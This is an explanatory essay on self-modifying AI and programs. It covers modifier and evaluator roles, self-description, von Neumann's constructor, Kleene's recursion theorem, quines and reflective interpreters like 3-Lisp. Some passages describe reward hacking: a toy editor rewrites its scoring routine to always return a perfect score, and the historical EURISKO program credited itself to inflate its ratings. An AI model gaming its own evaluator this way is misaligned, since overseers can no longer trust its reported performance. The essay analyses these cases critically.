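# Self-modifying AI and the difference between the thought that modifies and the structure it modifies

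## What are the parts of a system that modifies itself?

A self-modifying system is a program, or an agent built from programs, that can change the instructions or settings by which it operates. This has been possible since the first stored-program computers, which keep instructions in the same memory as data and can therefore overwrite them. Current examples range from a neural network bundled with the optimiser that adjusts it to agents in which a language model rewrites the code around it. In ordinary software development, the programmer who makes a change is clearly distinct from the program being changed. In a self-modifying system, both roles belong to the same system, so the sentence "the system improved itself" doesn't specify which part made the change and which part was changed. This ambiguity can lead to several different mistakes, which are easiest to see in a very small program.

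Suppose a depot uses a program with four parts to send parcels to loading bays. SOLVE holds the sorting rules. EDIT looks for improvements to the program and writes them into it. SCORE applies the sorting rules to ten test parcels and returns the number that end up in the right bay; the program keeps a change only if this number rises. NOTES is a file that describes how the program works, and EDIT reads it before every change. SCORE currently returns 6.

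EDIT is the modifier, the part or process that proposes and carries out a change. SCORE is the evaluator, the part or standard that decides whether the change stays. NOTES is the self-description, the system's own representation of its structure or behaviour, which may be wrong. The target is whatever a given change alters, so it may be SOLVE in one change and EDIT in another. Sorting parcels is object-level work, and working on the machinery that sorts them is meta-level work. The stored program is the text on the disk, the running process is the computation started from that text, and the successor is the version of the system after a change.

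Some of these differences are easy to miss because the word "program" has several meanings. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, use it for a plan of future actions, an activity under way and a record of past actions. They add that any item in a system is at a given moment either data or an executable action, and cannot be both unless it is duplicated. So when EDIT rewrites one of its own lines, the line exists both as text, which EDIT can overwrite, and as an instruction, which the machine is carrying out. This distinction depends on the level of description, since a program at one level can be data at another. All of EDIT is data to the interpreter, the software that reads and executes source code.

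"Itself" is just as ambiguous. "The parcel sorter modified itself" is true if EDIT rewrote a rule in SOLVE, so one part changed another and "itself" refers to the whole system. It is also true if EDIT rewrote EDIT, so the modifier and the target are the same part. It can mean that the running process changed the stored program but will behave as before until someone restarts it. Or it can mean that the present version wrote a successor, a different program that will do tomorrow's sorting. A careless speaker might say it when only NOTES had changed, although changing the description of a rule doesn't change how parcels are sorted.

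### Four errors in the parcel sorter

Thórisson and colleagues warn that being able to program itself does not necessarily make a system better than a conventional one, because its performance can go wrong in more ways. The parcel sorter can go wrong in at least four ways.

The four test parcels that fail weigh between 20 and 30 kg and belong in the freight bay, but SOLVE sends them to regional bays. According to NOTES, this happens because rule 7, which sends heavy parcels to freight, has a threshold of 30 kg. EDIT therefore lowers the threshold to 20 kg. The edit contains no programming error, but it doesn't help the four parcels because it was based on an outdated description of SOLVE. Last year a programmer added rule 3, which sends every parcel with a legible postcode to a regional bay, and forgot to update NOTES. All ten test parcels have a legible postcode, so none of them reaches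 rule 7. SCORE returns 6 again, and the program discards the change. NOTES still contains the same explanation, so the next round of editing starts from the same false premise.

Suppose EDIT applies a patch, a list of changes to a program's text, with six steps that each identify a line by its number. Steps 1 and 2 alter SOLVE. Step 3 replaces the routine EDIT uses to find a line, and the new routine counts from zero where the old one counted from one. Steps 4 to 6 alter SOLVE again but use line numbers from the old count, so each change is made one line too low. The error occurs because one version of EDIT started the patch and another finished it. Both versions work correctly, and the patch was correct for the version that started it.

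Whether this happens depends on when the machine loads the program into memory. If it loaded all of EDIT beforehand, the old routine completes the patch and the new one takes over at the next start. If it fetches each routine from the disk when needed, the switch comes right after step 3. SCORE may well return a lower number afterwards. But if the program also undoes rejected patches by line number, the new EDIT does the undoing and misses the intended lines again.

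A change to the modifier can also fail by covering too much. To help the depot's engineers trace what happened, EDIT adds a rule to its own code that every write to storage produces a log entry. Storing that entry is also a write, so it produces a second entry, which produces a third, and the program never gets back to the parcels. Every description is accurate and every step runs correctly, but the rule has no exception for the writes that it causes. SCORE would have rejected the change, but the endless logging prevents it from running.

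Finally, EDIT replaces the body of SCORE with a single instruction to return 10. Six parcels are still in the right bay, as before. Whether the system keeps this change depends on which version of SCORE evaluates it. The old SCORE returns 6, which is no improvement, so the system discards the change. The new SCORE returns 10, so the system keeps it. From then on, the score is no longer evidence of how well the parcels are sorted, because even a successor that put every parcel in the wrong bay would get 10.

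Something close to this occurred in EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that wrote its own rules of thumb and rated the worth of each. Yudkowsky (2001) quotes Lenat's account in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. One new rule earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. Whenever EURISKO produced a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. It falsified the records that the evaluator used, rather than rewriting the evaluator itself as EDIT did with SCORE. Lenat's eventual remedy was a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

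### Yudkowsky on seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, discussed EURISKO because he was trying to design a much more ambitious system, a "seed AI". He used the term for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, with full access to its own source code. It covered everything from an infant system that blindly mutates bits of its code to a mature one that can alter any byte of memory it can read. No mature seed AI existed, so his claims about one are arguments about a hypothetical design.

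Yudkowsky's main claim is that a self-modifying AI's beliefs about its design and the design itself are "in some sense, interchangeable". He called the AI's description of itself the self-image. A feature survives repeated rewriting only if the self-image includes it, since otherwise some other change will overwrite it. The AI must also have a justification for the feature under its current goals, or it will remove the feature as dead code. His example was a special piece of code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green whatever its sensors register. He thought the belief would last until the AI could form beliefs about its own beliefs, when it would notice the anomaly and correct it.

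The parcel sorter suggests when this holds. If EDIT rewrote SOLVE from NOTES every time, rule 3, which NOTES omits, would disappear at the next rewrite, and the false statement about rule 7 would become true. But if EDIT only patches single lines, NOTES can stay wrong for years. So the interchangeability seems to hold for one way of rewriting, not for self-modification in general. Yudkowsky did limit the claim to mature AIs, which presumably would inspect themselves far more thoroughly than EDIT does.

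In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also wrote that thoughts float on top of the system that programmers or evolution built, and that nobody can program a thought the way one programs code. He was writing about control, and he doubted that built-in prohibitions could bind a mind able to rewrite them. He drew a related distinction within the goal system, between the content of a goal and its representation in memory. A man who says he must go on caring about hamburgers because otherwise he would own fewer hamburgers is arguing in a circle, but someone who refuses a lobotomy because he values his intelligence is not. His frontal lobes take part in the decision, but they are machinery that serves the value. In the depot, SCORE likewise serves the aim of correct sorting, and an edit that makes it return 10 is a loss when judged by that aim.

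Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided a self-improving process into an improver and a content base that it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself. His examples include evolution acting on the genes of early humans and their ancestors, and human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but the brains that acquire it have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, changes to the content feed back directly into the intelligence of the improver. An AI that has improved one of its own components is part of the cause of that component, so any later gain in the AI's intelligence may allow it to improve the component again.

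He did not conclude that this must lead to rapid growth. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the effective work in the early stages. Human culture has grown roughly exponentially, but strong self-improvement has no precedent, so that record doesn't set a lower bound on its speed at the start or an upper bound later.

In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, a mailing-list reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky (2002) applied the same distinction to three kinds of brain that Goertzel had described. The first, the human brain, has fixed low-level learning algorithms and acquires its higher-level techniques, which Yudkowsky classed as weak self-improvement, or learning. The second could add new neurotransmitters, and the third could replace its neurons with entirely different structures. Yudkowsky classed both as strong self-improvement, but the difference between them seemed to him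 to be that between consciously modifying cognitive content and consciously modifying source code. In *Levels of Organization*, he observed that people can have thoughts about thoughts but not about individual neurons, and that they lack introspective access to things like how they form memories or allocate attention.

By this standard, EDIT is a weak self-improver if it only ever improves SOLVE and a strong one if it writes a better EDIT. Changing EDIT is therefore necessary for strong self-improvement but far from sufficient. In the line-counting error, EDIT did rewrite itself, but the new routine was different but no better, and the switch spoiled the rest of the patch. In the logging error, the rewritten EDIT never finished its first write.

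*Levels of Organization* also discusses when a description is a *self*-description. Yudkowsky imagined an AI called Aisa that tracks which heuristics "Aisa" uses and how well they work. He argued that Aisa could model a thing called "Aisa" without yet modelling itself. The difference matters in planning. Aisa might predict, based on a model of a similar AI called Aileen, that Aileen will use a certain heuristic. When Aisa controls the heuristic, such a statement can be a plan that helps bring about what it describes. NOTES could describe a parcel sorter very well and still not be a self-description, if nothing linked it to the sorter that EDIT is about to change.

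### Koch's rules, mechanisms and criteria

Dividing a system into an improver and a content base leaves no separate place for SCORE. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Florentin Koch, 2026) provides one by dividing a system's organisation into functional rules, modification mechanisms and evaluation criteria. Koch intends this model for human minds as well as machines, and uses "rule" loosely for any structure that constrains a class of operations. In gradient-based learning, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The weights count as rules, the optimiser as a mechanism and the loss function as a criterion. In a simple system, one component may play more than one of these roles, but Koch wants the analysis to keep them separate.

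In his notation the organisation at time t is O(t) = (Φ(t), M(t), N(t)), with Φ for the rules, M for the mechanisms and N for the criteria. If x is the system's momentary state and W the state of its environment, then

(x(t+1), O(t+1)) = F(x(t), O(t), W(t)).

An ordinary program changes x but not O. When a parcel moves from the belt to a bay, for example, the rules stay the same. A self-modifying system changes O as well. A single modification has the form R′ = M(R, N, W), where a mechanism M takes an existing rule R, the criterion N and the circumstances W, and produces a new rule R′.

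Koch classifies modifications along two independent dimensions. One is depth, which is how far up the organisation the target lies. Depth has four regimes.

| Regime | What changes | Koch's artificial example | Parcel sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | Nothing in the organisation | An automaton with a fixed transition table | SOLVE sorts a parcel |
| 2. Local | A low-level rule | Weight updates, if the optimiser is part of the system | EDIT changes a threshold that SOLVE uses |
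| 3. Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | A search over network designs that runs inside the system | EDIT rewrites EDIT |
| 4. Evaluative | An evaluation criterion | No uncontroversial current example | EDIT rewrites SCORE |

The edit to rule 7 changed a low-level rule, so it belongs to the local regime even though the score stayed at 6. The score didn't change because only a parcel without a legible postcode could reach that rule, and the test set contains none. The structural regime is fairly broad. It includes both a new order in which SOLVE tries its rules and a new version of EDIT, although only the new EDIT changes how later edits are made. Thórisson and colleagues had divided self-programming differently, into three levels: composing programs from given actions, creating new basic actions, and changing the principles by which a system does either. They don't give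 evaluation its own level. Koch does, but this raises the problem that approving a change of criterion requires some criterion.

The other dimension is the role of self-description. A modification is blind if no representation of the target or the mechanism helps cause it, as when EDIT tries random changes without opening NOTES. It is reflexive if such a representation helps cause the choice or execution of the change. In an intermediate case, a representation exists but doesn't affect the change, as when NOTES is detailed and accurate but EDIT never reads it. Depth and reflexivity vary separately, so a system could blindly change its own criterion, or could consult an elaborate self-description before adjusting one small rule. A reflexive modification can also be wrong. Koch allows that internal access may be partial, compressed or inaccurate, and the edit to rule 7 came directly from a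 false representation.

Performance can improve after a change under more than one regime, so improvement alone doesn't let an outside observer tell them apart. Koch proposes a transfer test. After a local modification, the system should do its task differently but learn new tasks much as it did before. After a structural modification, the way it learns should change across several tasks. In the depot, one would give the sorter new kinds of parcel and check whether EDIT now finds improvements faster, as well as whether the old ten parcels are sorted correctly. To establish reflexivity, one would have to measure separately what the system represents about itself, what it can change, and whether the representation contributes to the change. Koch reports no experiments of his own, so these tests remain proposals.

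The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A network alone, a network with its optimiser, and a whole pipeline that designs and trains networks are three different objects, and Koch insists that anyone who speaks of self-modification say which one they mean. If a trainer outside the boundary adjusts the weights, the network changes but does not change itself. A wider boundary can include the trainer, but it does not give the network any new ability. An engineer's ability to read and alter the weights also does not show that the network can do either. By this account, an ordinary language model does not modify its weights when it answers a question, and fine-tuning counts as self-modification only for a larger system that contains the training machinery and starts it.

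## How can a program contain a description of itself?

The parcel sorter's NOTES file left out rule 3, so EDIT changed a rule that made no difference. A complete NOTES would have to describe itself as well, because NOTES is one of the program's four parts. Adding that description makes NOTES longer, the longer NOTES needs a longer description, and so on without end. If the description has to be a literal copy, the task is impossible, because a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, since the part would be shorter than the whole.

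The regress arises only if the program must store its entire description. It could instead store a description of everything except the description itself, and produce the missing part by copying the stored one.

### Von Neumann's machine and its tape

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this solution in the 1940s, when he asked how a machine must be organised to build another machine like itself. He imagined a machine, made of three components and a tape, floating among loose parts. The constructor, A, can read a description of any machine and assemble that machine from the parts. The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller, C, operates A and B in the right order. The tape carries a description of A, B and C, but not of itself.

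When the machine reproduces, C first has B make two copies of the tape. C then has A read one copy, which A uses up, and build a new A, B and C. Finally, C attaches the other copy to the new machine and separates the two machines. The offspring has all three components and a tape that describes them, so it can reproduce in the same way.

The machine uses the tape twice. A follows the marks on it as instructions, and B copies them as data. If A had to build the new tape too, the tape would need to describe itself and the regress would return. B avoids this because it can copy any tape without a description of it.

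This arrangement also determines which changes last. Suppose the tape also describes a component, D, that does some other job. If a random disturbance alters the description of D, the offspring gets the altered D and the altered tape, and passes both on. If the disturbance damages the description of A, B or C, the offspring may be unable to reproduce. But if it alters only D itself, the offspring doesn't inherit the change, because A builds from the tape alone.

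### The same trick in 31 characters

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source text. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first statement stores the 16-character string `s=%r;print(s%%s)` as `s`. The second prints the result of `s%s`. The percent sign between the two names is Python's formatting operator, which inserts the value on its right into the template string on its left.

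Python works through the template from left to right. It leaves `s=` as it is. At `%r` it inserts the value of `s` in quotation marks, which gives `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'`. It leaves `;print(s` as it is, turns `%%` into a single percent sign, and finishes with `s)`. The output is therefore

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

which is the program again. Python doesn't look for formatting codes in the material it has just inserted, so the double percent sign inside the quotation marks stays double.

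The string on the left of the operator serves as the tape that A reads, because Python carries out its formatting codes. The same string on the right is data to copy. It describes the whole program except its own contents, and `%r` marks where those contents belong.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

A quine could be a peculiarity of Python's formatting codes. The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938, before there were computers to run such programs. His second recursion theorem concerns any program p that takes two inputs. It guarantees that there is a program p\* with one input such that, for every input d,

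p\*(d) = p(p\*, d).

The p\* inside the brackets is the text of p\*. So a programmer can write p to take the text of a program as its first input, and the theorem provides a program p\* that does what p would do if that text were p\*'s own. If p returns its first input, p\* prints itself. If p checks whether its two inputs are identical, p\* recognises its own text. If p applies the edit d to its first input, p\* accepts an edit and prints an edited copy of itself. An exact version of EDIT could work this way.

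The proof needs one tool, a specialiser. Given a program q with two inputs and a fixed value a, it writes a new program, spec(q, a), that already contains a and asks only for the second input. So running spec(q, a) on d gives the same result as running q on a and d. Now let r be the program that specialises its first input to itself and then runs p on the result:

r(q, d) = p(spec(q, q), d).

Take p\* to be spec(r, r). Then

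p\*(d) = r(r, d) = p(spec(r, r), d) = p(p\*, d).

In spec(r, r), the text of r is both the program to specialise and the value to put inside it. The program p\* contains a quotation of r, which is shorter than p\*, and builds its own full text from that quotation when it runs.

In *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, Jones (2013) carries out this construction in a language with no tests or loops. Programs in that language can do little more than assign values and take lists apart or put them together. Each finishes within a fixed number of steps, provided the computer stores repeated pieces of text only once. A program therefore doesn't need to be sophisticated, or even written in a general-purpose language, to obtain its own text.

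Kleene's theorem lets a program obtain its own stored text, but not a record of its running process. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) argues that referring to something is an operation, so it takes time and changes the system that does it, however slightly. On this account, self-reference is a spiral rather than a circle, because the system reaches a slightly later version of itself. This makes little practical difference for a quine, because its stored text stays the same while it runs. But a program that tried to list everything in its working memory would change that memory by writing the list.

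### Simulating oneself before editing

A program that can print its own text still has no way of choosing a good edit. The introspective self-improvement program, a theoretical design from 2026, adds one. It recovers its own text, simulates the program with that text for at most T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation, and writes a modified text that becomes its successor. If x is the program's text, f_T the simulator, V the evaluator and M the modifier, the successor is

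M(V(f_T(x))).

Each stage passes x along with its own result, so M receives the text it must edit as well as the verdict on it.

The designers derive their program from a variant of Kleene's theorem by the logician Hartley Rogers. Rogers showed that for any procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e). But if f is the whole sequence of simulating, evaluating and modifying, this gives a program that behaves just like its own successor, which is an odd starting point for self-improvement. Kleene's own version fits better. If p(q, d) is M(V(f_T(q))), then p\* outputs a modified version of itself. The designers' full definition does require the program to output its successor, so the problem seems to lie in the derivation, not the design.

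The designers also need the limit T because Rogers's version applies only to procedures that always finish, and simulating an arbitrary program may go on forever. Kleene's version permits programs that never finish, but without the limit the program would have to simulate its entire run and would never stop. The regress that von Neumann removed from the description would return in the running time. If the program stopped after n steps, it would have to simulate all n of them, using at least one step for each, and also recover its text and evaluate the result. That would take more than n steps, which is a contradiction.

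With the limit, the program finishes, but it simulates only the first T steps of its run, which it spends recovering its text and starting to simulate itself. The simulation ends before the program evaluates or modifies anything. A useful version would have to do some ordinary work before simulating itself, or simulate only the part that does the ordinary work. In the depot, that would mean running SOLVE on test parcels.

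Simulations within simulations are also slow. Suppose it takes 20 steps to simulate one. If T is a million, the outer simulation takes 20 million steps, and the program inside it can simulate at most 50,000 steps of itself. The next level down gets at most 2,500, and the one after that 125. Without a limit at the top, each further level multiplies the number of steps needed. Jones describes an experiment in which a program built by Kleene's method calculated factorials by calling an interpreter on its own text. To calculate n factorial, the interpreter had to interpret itself through n levels, so the time grew exponentially, although one would expect it to grow linearly.

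The experimenters restored linear growth by changing the language. They added a symbol whose value is the text of the running program, and let programs call the interpreter that was already running them. Every program in the new language had to run through an interpreter, which slowed it down considerably. But the interpreter needs the program's text anyway, so supplying it was easy.

### Why an edit script is data

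In the design, M can make its changes with an edit script, which is a list of replacements. Each entry specifies a block of the program, a position in that block, the number of symbols to remove and the symbols to insert. The script changes nothing until an editing routine reads it. The routine applies the entries from right to left, so a replacement that lengthens the text doesn't shift the positions of those not yet applied.

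The parcel sorter's six-step patch went wrong because step 3 replaced the routine that was finding the lines for steps 4 to 6. That can't happen here, because the current program writes out the complete text of its successor and stops before the successor starts. The old editing routine therefore applies every entry, including any that replace the editing routine.

Each program in the design has a body, which does the work, and a description from which it can reconstruct the body. M edits the body and then generates a new description to match. If it edited only the body, the next generation would work from an outdated description, as EDIT did with NOTES.

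The most delicate part of the body is the kernel, which contains the simulator, the copying mechanism and the controller. The designers have the program replace it in three steps. The program first stores the new kernel as inactive data. Its successor then changes the setting that determines where execution starts, so the new kernel takes over at the next start. Once the old kernel is idle, the program can overwrite it. Each step leaves a complete program that can still modify itself, and no kernel overwrites the instructions it is running.

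### What the theorems assume

The designers prove three main theorems about programs of this kind. In their completeness theorem, they claim that some finite series of modifications can turn any such program into any source text. Every program along the way must be a working self-modifier of the same kind, but the final text can be anything, including a program that crashes immediately.

The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible string of symbols in order, storing each as inactive data. Once it stores the desired text, a final modifier outputs that text as the successor. For a text of 1,000 binary digits, starting from nothing, this takes more than 10^300 steps. The proof also relies on substituting new evaluators and modifiers. But a particular program already has an evaluator and a modifier, and by the design's definition of a step these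 produce exactly one successor, so the program follows only one path. The theorem seems to show what the design could reach if someone were free to choose those components, not that any given program can turn itself into any other.

The designers also argue the converse, that complete self-modification requires an active body, a stored description of it and a mechanism that expands the description. They assume that the system gets no part of its own source text from outside and that it computes each edit itself, which rules out random mutation. The system must be able to write any content in any region, leave everything else unchanged, and still be able to modify itself afterwards. That last requirement needs some restriction, because a system that replaced its entire text with blanks could modify nothing.

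To make an edit that changes nothing, a self-modifying system must output a successor identical to itself, so it must be able to produce its whole text. It can't contain a literal copy of that text, so it must store a description and expand it into the full text, as a quine does.

This is convincing for systems that write out a whole new program each time. But a system that edits in place can make an empty edit by doing nothing, and EDIT can change a threshold without producing the rest of the program. The assumption about outside help also excludes a lot of ordinary software. A program that opens its own source file gets its text from the file system, and the programs in Jones's factorial example got theirs from the interpreter. The designers regard such systems as not fully autonomous because they depend on external support. But every program depends on a machine to run it, and it isn't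 obvious why reading a file should determine whether a program is fully autonomous.

The third theorem concerns evaluation. If a standard depends only on what a program computes, and some programs meet it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it meets the standard. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. We can see why with the parcel sorter. For any program h, we can write a successor that runs h first and then sorts every parcel correctly. This successor is excellent if h finishes, but it never sorts anything if h runs forever. A procedure that could always identify an excellent successor could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that.

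The result rules out a single procedure that is right about every program. It leaves open whether a system can know that some changes are improvements, since an evaluator may accept only changes it can establish to be good and reject some good ones as a result. It also doesn't cover standards such as speed, which depend on how a program computes its results as well as on what they are. Limiting the simulation to T steps gives an evaluator that always reaches an answer, but the answer applies only to those T steps. SCORE has the same limitation, since it can count correct bays for ten parcels but doesn't measure how the program would handle an eleventh.

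The designers show that the same framework can accommodate the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. They replace the evaluator with a proof checker and the modifier with a proof searcher.

### The conjectured threshold

Von Neumann thought there was a threshold of complexity for machines that build machines. Below it, each generation is simpler than the last, and above it, machines can build others at least as complex as themselves. By analogy, the designers of the introspective self-improvement program propose an "introspection threshold". They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with the kind of architecture they describe. They also suggest, informally, that systems below the threshold get worse while those at or above it make lasting gains. Their formal version does not guarantee that performance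 will rise.

These results don't prove the conjecture. The theorem about bodies and descriptions comes closest, but it concerns the ability to make every possible edit. A system could improve for a long time with far less, for instance by revising only its sorting rules. Von Neumann's machine also makes the informal version doubtful. With random changes to the tape and selection among the offspring, its descendants can become more capable, although none of them simulates itself or computes an edit. They do need a description that they can copy and carry out, but the case for also requiring self-simulation is much weaker.

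Kleene's theorem shows only that suitable programs exist, so it can't settle whether a particular system has crossed such a threshold. The depot's engineers could use his construction to build a sorter that recovers its exact text, but their existing sorter would still be working from NOTES. To classify a real system, we would have to check whether it can obtain its own text and whether the text it writes becomes the program that runs next. The designers conclude that the available evidence doesn't show current language models to have crossed the threshold.

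If the engineers built the better sorter, EDIT would have the text of rule 3, but it would still have to work out that rule 3 catches parcels before rule 7 can. Simulating SOLVE on the four heavy parcels would show this directly, so EDIT could avoid the useless change to the threshold. But the sorter could also predict exactly what score it would get from the edit that makes SCORE return 10, and the program would still keep that edit if the new SCORE evaluated it.

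## What happens when a program changes the interpreter that runs it?

A program built by Kleene's method can print its own stored text, but it has no record of what its running process is doing. The interpreter that executes the text keeps that record. While executing SOLVE, for example, it tracks the parcel's weight, the rule it has reached and the work that remains. Most programming languages don't give the program access to this record. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1982) describes 3-Lisp, a language that lets a program read and change the record.

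3-Lisp is a dialect of Lisp, a language in which programs have the same form as data. Reflection is a program's ability to inspect and alter its own structure or its interpreter while it runs. Lisp programs could already examine and rewrite program text, but existing languages gave programs little ability to inspect or alter their interpreters.

### Causal connection

Smith illustrated the difficulty with a program that repairs electronic circuits. Its engineers might want it to assume that the power supply works unless someone has reported a fault. Suppose the program reasons with a theorem prover that accepts only what follows from its premises. The engineers could add a sentence describing a reasoner that makes such assumptions. The prover could then derive conclusions about that reasoner, but it would still assume nothing about the power supply, because describing a way of reasoning doesn't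 make the prover use it.

The missing element is a causal connection, which Maes defines in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) as a link between a system's internal structures and the things they represent, such that a change in either produces a corresponding change in the other. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system has this kind of link to itself.

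The connection between the thought and the structure it modifies has to work in both directions. Smith imagined falling out of his canoe and realising that he should lean downstream when he leaves an eddy. To work this out, he had to remember what he was doing before he capsized, and the realisation would be useless if it didn't change how he paddled afterwards.

NOTES and the parcel sorter are not causally connected, so changing one does not change the other. If they were, EDIT would have found rule 3 in the description. But it could still have made a bad edit, and any edit to the description would have taken effect at once.

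### Stepping up a level

Smith (1984) later listed three requirements for a reflective system. It must contain an account of itself, that account must be systematically connected to the system, and the system must have a vantage point from which to examine itself. The program that lists everything in its working memory illustrates why the vantage point matters, since writing the list changes that memory.

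In 3-Lisp, a program gets its vantage point by calling a reflective procedure, which runs as part of the interpreter rather than as part of the program. Suppose one line of a program looks up the price for a parcel's weight and doubles that price, but one parcel's weight is missing. The programmer can put a call to a reflective procedure in place of the weight. The procedure receives descriptions of the environment, which holds the current values of the program's variables, and of the continuation, which is the rest of the calculation (here, taking a weight, looking up its price and doubling that price). The procedure might estimate the weight from other values in the environment and pass 25 kg to the continuation, and the calculation would carry on as usual. The procedure could also discard the continuation and start something else, in which case the program would never work out the price.

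The reflective procedure is written in 3-Lisp too, so it needs an interpreter of its own, with its own environment and continuation. Another reflective procedure could inspect those, and would need a third interpreter. Smith therefore defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, all written in 3-Lisp, each of which runs the one below. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter at level 1, that interpreter's interpreter at level 2, and so on.

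A reflective procedure that lists the state of level 0 writes the list at level 1 while level 0 waits, so writing it doesn't change level 0. Smith kept a separate continuation for each level to prevent unwanted interactions between them. The list leaves out the state of level 1, but a procedure at level 2 could describe that. A program can therefore get a full description of any level, but only from the level above.

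In 3-Lisp, a program can safely change the interpreter that runs it because the modifier and the target are on different levels, even though both are written in the same language. When a reflective procedure at level 1 changes how the computation at level 0 proceeds, the interpreter at level 2 carries out the procedure's instructions and does not change.

### How an infinite tower runs on a finite machine

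Taken literally, the tower could never start, because level 1 does nothing until level 2 runs it, level 2 waits for level 3, and so on. Maes explains that languages of this kind use a second interpreter, written in another language, which must behave exactly as the one in the tower would. For 3-Lisp, Smith wrote this second interpreter in MacLisp, an existing Lisp dialect.

In *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1984), Jim des Rivières and Smith always place this built-in interpreter just above the highest level of the tower at which the program's own code runs. A program without reflective procedures needs only the built-in interpreter, at level 1. If the program calls a reflective procedure, level 1 must contain a 3-Lisp interpreter for the procedure to inspect, and the built-in interpreter runs both from level 2. If that procedure moves up another level, the built-in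 interpreter has to run at level 3. Any levels above the built-in interpreter would only repeat routine interpretation, so the machine can leave them out without changing the result.

The machine can't determine in advance how many levels a program will need, so the design by des Rivières and Smith shifts levels during the run. When the program calls a reflective procedure, the machine constructs the environment and continuation that a 3-Lisp interpreter at level 1 would have had by then, and carries on from level 2. The designers assume that the upper levels would have done nothing unusual up to that point, so their state is predictable. A program that finishes can step up only a finite number of times, so the machine has to construct only a finite number of levels. The machine could also start with one level and restart the program whenever it needed another, but each new run would repeat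 the old one, and the system would have to store all input and output to avoid, for example, printing the same label twice.

The interpreters in the tower are metacircular, meaning they are written in the language they interpret. According to Maes, this guarantees the causal connection, because the program that describes the system is also the program that runs it. But on a real machine the built-in interpreter executes much of the code, so the description is accurate only if the programmers made the built-in interpreter behave the same way as the metacircular ones. 3-Lisp programs also cannot access the built-in interpreter that runs them.

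### One name for two kinds of slot

Denker, Suen and Ducasse (2008) point out in *The Meta in Meta-object Architectures* that towers of interpreters are too slow in practice. Mainstream languages therefore use a more limited arrangement, in which objects called metaobjects control particular operations of the language. In one such language, the Common Lisp Object System (CLOS), data structures are objects that store their values in named slots. An object of the class "point", for instance, has slots x and y. A programmer can use all of ordinary CLOS to write an extension that changes what happens when a program reads or writes a slot. This makes extensions short but removes the separation between levels that the tower provided.

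Chiba, Kiczales and Lamping (1996), in *Avoiding Confusion in Metacircularity*, demonstrated the problem with an extension that records every use of a slot. Suppose a program creates a point, sets x to 3, reads x and sets y to 5. Its history should then be

```
((set x 3) (get x) (set y 5))
```

The obvious way to write the extension is to give every point a third, hidden slot called "history". To read x, the new read operation adds an entry to this slot and then calls the original operation to fetch the value.

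But to add an entry, the extension must first read the existing history. The history is in a slot of a point, so reading it starts the new read operation again. Before that operation can return the history, it must record the read, which requires reading the history again. The program never reads x. This is the same loop as in the parcel sorter's logging error.

The standard fix is a test that skips the recording when the slot is called "history". Chiba and colleagues accept that this stops the loop, but they consider it ad hoc, hard to reason about and not effective in general. It also fails to hide the extra slot, so a program that looks up the slots of the class "point" gets "history" as well as x and y. Someone debugging a program that uses points would see a slot that is only part of the extension's machinery, and might start to rely on it.

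Chiba and colleagues trace both faults to the same cause. Once the extension exists, there are two kinds of slot. Extended slots keep a history, and the extension stores its data in ordinary slots, which don't. But the system has only one object and one class for both, so when the extension's author meant "read the ordinary slot", CLOS could only interpret this as "read the extended slot". They call this implementation level conflation. The line-counting error in the depot was similar, because "the routine that finds a line" meant one routine before step 3 of the patch and another after it.

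They considered two other ways of separating the slots before proposing their own. One is to store all the histories in the class, in a table that lists each point with its history. This stops the loop, but the programmer has to build and search the table by hand, even though CLOS can already attach data to an object. The other is to add a more primitive kind of storage beneath the slots, called fields, where the extension can keep its history. But the extension's author then has to learn a second, clumsier system, and slots and fields together provide only two levels. If another extension saved points permanently in a database, there would be ordinary points, permanent points and permanent points with a history, and two of the three would have to share a level.

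Their solution, the meta-helix, uses the same language at every level but gives each level its own objects. The class "point" has the slots x and y and keeps a history. A separate class, "point\*", has three ordinary slots, "history", x and y. Each point contains little more than a link to the point\* that implements it. When a program reads x from a point, the extension follows the link, reads and updates the history in the point\*, and then reads x there. The point\* belongs to a class without the extension, so none of these operations needs its own entry in the history. If a program asks for the slots of "point", it gets only x and y. For a further extension, the programmer adds another class and link.

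The programmer can still use all of CLOS, but must say at each step which version of the object an operation applies to. The design also can't prevent every mistake. Because the two classes look so similar, a programmer might define "point" as a special case of "point\*", but then "point" would inherit the history slot and the confusion would return. If someone implements slots with a history using other slots with a history, the system will create implementing classes forever. Chiba and colleagues say that the meta-helix removes only the unnecessary circularities.

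### Recording that execution is at the meta level

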